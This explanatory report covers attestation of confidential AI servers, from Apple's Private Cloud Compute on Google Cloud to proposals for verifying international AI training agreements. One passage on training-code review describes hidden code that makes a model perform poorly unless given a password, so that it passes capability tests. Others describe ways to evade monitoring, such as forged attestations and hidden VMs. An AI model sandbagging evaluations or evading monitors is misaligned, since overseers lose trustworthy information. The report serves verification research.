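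Husain and Nguyen's experiment shows why somebody has to study a server's binary, because the client's check can't distinguish the dishonest server from the honest one. The experiment doesn't show that Apple keeps photographs, and they don't claim that it does. They approved the dishonest server themselves, and their test system had neither PCC's limits on outgoing data nor its erasure of the disk at restart. With Apple's log, researchers could also study the binary and might find the extra code. Husain and Nguyen recommend that Apple deny the photo program permanent storage and outgoing connections unless it needs them, and let independent reviewers verify those limits. Such limits are easier to check than everything a program might compute.

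### The same promise on other companies' hardware

Apple built its newest models with technology from Google's Gemini. The most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using tools on a user's behalf, run on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs in Google Cloud. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported the expansion on 8 June. Apple still runs its own servers alongside Google's, according to InfoQ (2026), and the companies haven't disclosed which Google Cloud regions they use or how much capacity Apple has.

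| | Apple's data centres | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security | Apple's Secure Enclave and Secure Boot | Intel TDX, NVIDIA's confidential computing and Google's Titan chip |
| Control of the hardware supply | Imaging, tamper switch and a certificate for each server | Append-only ledger of all the hardware |
| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple |
| Research access | Virtual machine on a Mac | Public tools and access to live servers in a research mode, both promised |

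A customer who rents an ordinary confidential VM doesn't usually verify the host software, but a hostile host might still learn something through side channels, such as the timing of a program's memory accesses. Apple therefore includes the firmware, the host and guest operating systems, and the application in the trusted computing base, the set of components that the system's security depends on. It promises transparency and a ban on privileged access for every layer.

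This makes the list longer and harder to coordinate. A cloud provider can normally patch its host software without involving the VM's owner, but if the host is part of the verified system, somebody has to approve and log a new measurement for each patch. If the guest software changed every two weeks, the host software every month and the firmware every quarter, the number of approvals would rise from 26 a year for the guest alone to 42. An urgent fix from Intel or NVIDIA would also have to wait for Apple's approval, or servers with the fix would fail attestation.

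Apple can't take all its reference values from its suppliers, since NVIDIA's manifests leave out the driver's kernel modules. Apple didn't say in its announcement whether the ban on just-in-time compilation applies on Google Cloud.

Some of the original design carries over. A separate process reads incoming network data first, and the software that several requests share restarts frequently. The decryption keys are in another confidential VM with no external inputs, so an attacker who took over the model-serving program would not automatically get them.

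### Two roots of trust

A root of trust is a component whose evidence a verifier accepts without further proof, such as the chip that signs an attestation. Apple makes the root of trust in its own servers, but on Google Cloud it requires at least two roots from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if an attacker compromised it.

An attacker who extracts a signing key from an Intel processor could use it to forge a report for modified software. The forgery would work if Apple's devices accepted Intel's evidence alone. If they also require evidence rooted in Google's Titan chip, the attacker has to defeat that as well. If each root of trust had a 1 per cent chance of compromise in a year and the two were independent, the chance of both being compromised in the same year would be 0.01 per cent. Apple hasn't said which roots it pairs for which component.

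The real benefit is probably smaller, because Google has physical control of both chips and they are in the same building. The rule also doesn't protect against Apple itself. If Apple approved a malicious release, attestations from both roots would correctly show that the approved software was running.

Requiring two roots makes false alarms more likely. If each check rejects 0.1 per cent of healthy servers, requiring both rejects almost 0.2 per cent. This is less of a problem for Apple than for the operator of a training cluster, because a device that rejects one server can send its request to another.

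The hardware ledger makes it harder for someone to add their own machine to the service. Like Meta's log of AMD processors, it can't rule out tampering before enrolment.

### The preview and the missing detail

Not all of the protections were in place when Apple announced the expansion. Apple said it would add them gradually during a summer preview, while NVIDIA said its GPUs were already in use for the service. During those months, a device could confirm that Apple had approved the software on a Google Cloud server, but that approval didn't yet mean that every protection Apple had described was in place.

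Apple promised to explain the Google Cloud design in an updated security guide later in 2026. In November, Husain and Nguyen still based their account of it on the June announcement. The undated revised contents list that ConductAtlas copied doesn't mention Google Cloud, but it shows how much the service has grown, with separate entries for image generation, speech synthesis and the analysis of home security video. One new component handles conversations over a persistent connection and keeps a limited amount of information between requests. Apple promised in 2024 to delete a user's data as soon as it returned each response, so researchers now also have to check what this component keeps and when it deletes that information.

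## Proposals for verifying AI agreements between rival states

Apple, Google and Meta attest their servers to win customers' trust, and would lose that trust if customers caught them cheating. If two rival governments agreed to limit the training of very large models, each would want to check the other's data centres. But either government might order its data centre operators to cheat, with help from its chip designers and intelligence services.

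Researchers who study such agreements call the party under inspection the prover, and the foreign government or international body that inspects it the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the verifier's task in two. First, the prover declares what it used its AI chips for, and the verifier checks that these declarations are true and that the declared work is allowed. Second, the verifier establishes that the prover did no undeclared work, either on known chips or in a hidden data centre. The paper covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, because policing smaller jobs would take more precise and more intrusive methods.

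Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each a largely independent way to verify a whole agreement: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. The first layer relies on attested software on the prover's own machines.

### A certificate for every workload

In this layer, secure boot ensures that the AI chips and the CPUs controlling them start only approved system software, meaning firmware and an operating system. A private key in the hardware lets that software sign messages. Baker and colleagues outline the procedure:

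1. When the prover loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference, and where in memory the model weights and data will be.
2. The system software compares the declaration with the code and with the data moving through the cluster. Alternatively, it signs a log so that the verifier can make the comparison later.
3. The software, or a later test in a protected environment, checks whether the model, data and code obey the agreed rules.
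4. The machines sign a certificate that ties the result, such as a trained model, to the code and data that produced it.
5. The verifier makes sure that no certificates are missing. The chips can keep a secure count of them, or each certificate can state how much computing time the job used.

For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the certificates add up to 7 million, the prover has to explain the other 200,000.

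This software has a harder task than IMA, which only records the files a machine loads. The software has to recognise which numbers in memory are a model's weights, even if the prover disguises them as something harmless. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

The design also assumes that every AI chip and CPU in the cluster has a key that the prover can't read and a secure boot feature that the prover can't disable without leaving evidence. The chips have to check one another, because a single unapproved chip could exchange data without logging it. The approved firmware must also stay in control the whole time the machine runs, not just when the verifier asks for a report.

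Current chips may not be secure enough. Baker and colleagues cite Intel, which counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### A working demonstration with fine-tuning

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, and the startup Mithril Security built AICert, a much smaller system of this kind. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents it as a proof of concept. A TPM measures the machine's software as it boots. AICert then uses the TPM to bind the training procedure and data to the finished weights. The resulting certificate is useful because training twice with the same code and data can produce different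 weights, so an auditor can't simply repeat the training to check a developer's claim.

AICert works only for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and only with publicly available data on GPU machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. When Aguirre and Millet published it, no third party had audited it and nobody had tested its resistance to attack. They had also not yet addressed poisoned data. A certificate shows which dataset was used to fine-tune a model, but someone still has to check that dataset for poisoning.

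AICert's TPM is virtual, so the user has to trust the cloud provider that supplies it. That is reasonable for a company that wants to document how it trained a model, but it doesn't help a foreign verifier who suspects the provider.

### Two views of how soon verification could work

Two reports propose protected environments that run only code both sides have approved, and a data centre that both sides trust for sensitive checks. Scher and Thiergart wrote the first, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative later published the second, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues.

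Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by well-resourced states. They expect most of the methods they survey to need years of research, and suggest that physical inspections can often substitute for them until then. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure no one removes any.

In one of the most promising proposals, inspectors would limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a low-bandwidth link to the outside. The link would carry text answers to users but not the much larger volume of data that groups must exchange to train a big model together. The party being inspected could run any software it liked, so no list of approved software would be needed. This would help enforce a limit on large training runs, but not a rule about what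 a finished model may do.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, judging that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after about five years of serious effort. In their design, the prover's data centre gives the verifier cryptographic commitments, short values that make later changes to the data detectable without revealing the data. The prover later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre whose hardware both sides have inspected. Software there confirms that the data matches the commitments, runs the verifier's tests and releases only the results.

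The commitments could come from the confidential computing features of current chips, new networking hardware, or both. Using both would make cheating harder, but the benefit is smaller when one party controls the building that houses the hardware, as with Apple's two roots of trust on Google Cloud.

### Who approves a build, and how fast

Hardware vendors normally approve the system software for their chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier that doesn't trust a rival's vendor could have the vendor's key revoked and approve the software itself. A foreign body could then hold up a security patch for a country's most important data centres. Requiring signatures from both sides would prevent either from approving malicious software alone, but either could still delay a patch.

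Baker and colleagues don't estimate how long an approval would take. If the list included vLLM, which has a new release about every 12 days, a 30-day review would leave two or three releases waiting at any time.

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, argues that once a patch for a firmware flaw exists, the verifier should immediately treat machines running the old version as insecure. But if the patched version is still under review, neither version would pass attestation. The agreement would need a grace period, during which a prover could exploit the known flaw in its own machines.

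Harack and colleagues suggest a faster way to check training algorithms. The developer registers a digest of the code, and a domestic regulator with permission to read the code publishes its judgement, which the international verifier can challenge later. This keeps foreign officials away from the code, but the regulator works for the government being checked. A false endorsement would embarrass that government if it came to light, but Harack and colleagues expect this risk to make cheating only slightly less attractive.

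### Approving code that the verifier can't read

A developer can hand over a digest without revealing the code, but the digest doesn't tell the verifier what the code does.

Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides create the reference values for system software together. The two sides would emulate the start-up of a compliant machine inside a protected environment and record the measurements, giving the verifier values it could rely on without seeing the prover's private code. They would still have to agree that the emulated system was compliant.

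Training code is harder to verify because it contains some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues would let each side read the other's less sensitive code, while automated tests examined the hidden parts. In their example, hidden code could train a model to perform poorly unless the user enters a password, so that the model looks weak enough to pass a capability test. The verifier might need to inspect the algorithm closely to detect this, and enough such tests would reveal how the developer's methods work.

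The verifier could also use its tests to spy, for instance by running a secret test of whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. Harack and colleagues therefore let the prover refuse a test after seeing its code, but seeing the code also lets the prover prepare for the test. They suggest strictly modular code, assessors from neutral countries, and a rule that developers publish their algorithms after a few years, but don't claim that these measures solve the problem.

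### Why an approved framework can run a forbidden job

Even if the verifier could read and approve every line of PyTorch, the operator could still use it to train almost any model on any data. PyTorch's digest is the same whether the job uses permitted data or a prohibited set of biological sequences. The violation is in the data, the settings or the size of the training run.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya considers the covert use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to defend against. Such use could involve only software and weights that are on the approved list.

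The verifier could instead approve complete jobs, each with its own digest for the code, data and settings. But reviewers could not keep up with these jobs, just as they could not keep up with the container images that a research cluster produces every day.

Attesting one job also doesn't reveal what else the machine is doing. Gloria Z points out that a host could start a second, unmonitored VM beside an approved one. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, a prover that secretly diverted 1 per cent of capacity would reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 116 days.

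### A thin monitoring layer

One way to address these problems is to require approval only for the monitoring software. Baker and colleagues note that the verifier's own software has to work correctly, but the prover's applications don't necessarily have to. The prover could then change its frameworks, models and serving code every day without approval, and the verifier would never need to read them.

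A monitoring layer could also be small enough to examine properly. Some open-source hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines, have tens of thousands of lines of code, compared with millions in Linux. Auditors might be able to prove mathematically that such a program meets its specification. If the layer had four releases a year for each of five types of machine, the verifier would need to approve 20 builds a year, no matter how often PyTorch changed.

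A monitor in the hypervisor would detect every VM that starts, so the prover couldn't easily hide a second one. But confidential computing is designed to hide a VM's memory from the hypervisor, so the monitor could count confidential VMs without being able to inspect what they were running. The verifier would need another monitor inside each VM, or the prover would have to give up some of that confidentiality.

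GPU drivers are large and change often, which makes it harder to keep the approved layer thin. If the driver is part of that layer, each update needs approval. Otherwise, the monitor has to interpret the commands an untrusted driver sends to the GPU.

The reply is therefore more convincing for a layer that only records activity. Counting chip-hours and signing logs takes little code, and that code rarely has to change. Software that checks whether a job is allowed has to work with each new model design, so it would need updates almost as often as the frameworks do. The verifier can run that software on separate machines and update it without changing anything in the prover's data centre.

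Nobody has yet built such a layer to the standard rival states would need. The closest hardware proposal places a secure processor beside each AI chip, where it can save snapshots of the chip's memory. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. According to Baker and colleagues, funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on this approach.

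### Recording traffic and rechecking samples

Cankaya argues that rival states don't need a chip they both trust. The verifier would ignore the attestations of the prover's machines and check the traffic they exchange with the outside world:

1. The two sides enclose a group of AI machines so that every outside connection passes through a network tap.
2. The tap, a simple device with fixed logic, hashes the traffic and sends the hashes to the verifier. The prover keeps the traffic itself.
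3. The verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover has to supply the matching data to an isolated auditing system inside its own facility.
4. The auditing system repeats the computation and compares the result with the record. The heavy work can run on AI chips that neither side trusts, because those chips receive the inputs but not the answer that the prover claimed.
5. Each side checks the outcome on simple hardware of its own, and only a short result in an agreed format leaves the building.

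Optical splitters give the prover a copy of everything the verifier's devices send out, so the prover can check that the devices don't leak secrets.

This design needs no list of approved binaries. If the prover installs a new version of PyTorch, the taps keep working, and the prover only has to record enough detail for the auditors to repeat the computation. The draft still has an allowlist of models, because one of its example rules would require approval of every AI system before deployment. Deciding whether to add a model to that list takes judgement, though checking whether a model is on it is easy.

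Checking a random sample is enough to catch persistent cheating. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching a prover that falsifies one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre.

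Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs, could eventually replace the auditing hardware. In one existing system, a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took about 803 seconds of GPU time. At that rate, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. For a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handling 17 billion requests a day, if all those proofs passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of requests were false. Nearly 5 million requests a day could still be false. That may be tolerable under a rule about mass deployment, but not if a handful of requests could help someone build a weapon.

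### What the traffic approach costs

Exact checks are possible only if the prover avoids computations whose results depend on small timing differences and records details such as how many requests the server processed together. Autotuning can choose different GPU code on two identical servers, so the prover would have to record its choices too.

Training is harder to monitor than inference because the machines exchange far more data. The taps must either surround a whole training cluster or handle its fastest internal links. At 100 gigabytes a second, a rate Baker and colleagues give for connections between servers, a single tap would receive 8.6 petabytes a day. The prover couldn't keep all of that for long, so the taps would have to sample it.

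The facility also needs guards, cameras, regular inspections, and sensors to detect radio signals and other ways of sending data that bypass the taps. Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

A reader of the draft objected that the two sides would need, at a minimum, a trusted way to track chips. Otherwise a government and its companies could build a data centre that the verifier didn't know about. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem, but left it outside the draft because the solutions are more political than technical. Attestation has the same gap, since it only covers chips the verifier knows about. Scher and Thiergart would address it by tracking chips from the factory onward.

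Parts of the system are already in commercial use. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices to tap and record its trading network. A version adapted for use between rival states and combined with the auditing system exists only as a design.

### When the prover has the processor in its hands

Physical access to a processor can undermine its hardware attestation, and here the suspect owns the building. The proposals respond in different ways:

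| Proposal | Response to physical access | Already built | Only designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Chips that show signs of tampering, random inspections and five other layers of verification | Secure boot and confidential computing, but not at the strength needed | Certificates that cover every large job |
| AICert | Trust in the cloud provider | Attested fine-tuning on Azure | Training from scratch, support for confidential GPUs |
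| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors, cameras and enclosures that destroy the chip if someone opens them | Confidential computing on GPUs | Limits on links between chips, secure processors beside them |
| Harack and colleagues | Joint inspection, continuous monitoring and a second source of evidence in the network | Confidential computing on GPUs | Neutral data centre, networking hardware that makes commitments |
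| Cankaya | No reliance on the prover's chips, and physical protection for the taps | Commercial network taps | The complete system |

Attestation reports can also be forged in a way that guards and cameras don't prevent. Gloria Z explains that anyone who can certify new keys in a chip vendor's name can produce valid reports for any software without having a chip. A government might be able to force a vendor in its own country to certify such keys. Gloria Z hopes that open chip designs will eventually reduce the dependence on vendors, but open designs don't determine who holds the keys.

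The proposals also differ on whether inspectors could find a hidden flaw in a chip. Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart randomly sampled chips and scanning each layer with an electron microscope. Cankaya considers this unreliable and points to researchers who created a hidden malicious function by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without altering the visible layout. Cankaya's approach doesn't depend on settling this question, which is an advantage if states need an agreement soon.

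### Explaining a failed check to a rival

A mismatch between a record and a recomputation could mean that the prover cheated, that a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or that the auditing software misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation. But if the verifier accepted every excuse, a cheating prover could always blame a malfunction.

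Even a very low error rate would keep investigators busy. If each of 100,000 chips had a 0.01 per cent chance of a false mismatch on any day, investigators would have about ten cases a day to explain. Harack and colleagues add that AI chips often fail outright, so a chip that stops responding isn't reliable evidence of tampering. An inspector might have to be present each time a technician replaced a chip.

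Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier start by asking for clarification. It could then investigate a particular site, demand more intrusive checks, or ask the prover to pause a cluster. Each step takes more of the prover's time or reveals more of its secrets, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on what justifies it.

Commercial operators can usually rely on the vendor to explain a false alarm, as NVIDIA did for GPUs with repaired memory. A foreign verifier might suspect NVIDIA of covering for the prover, so it would want to examine the GPU.
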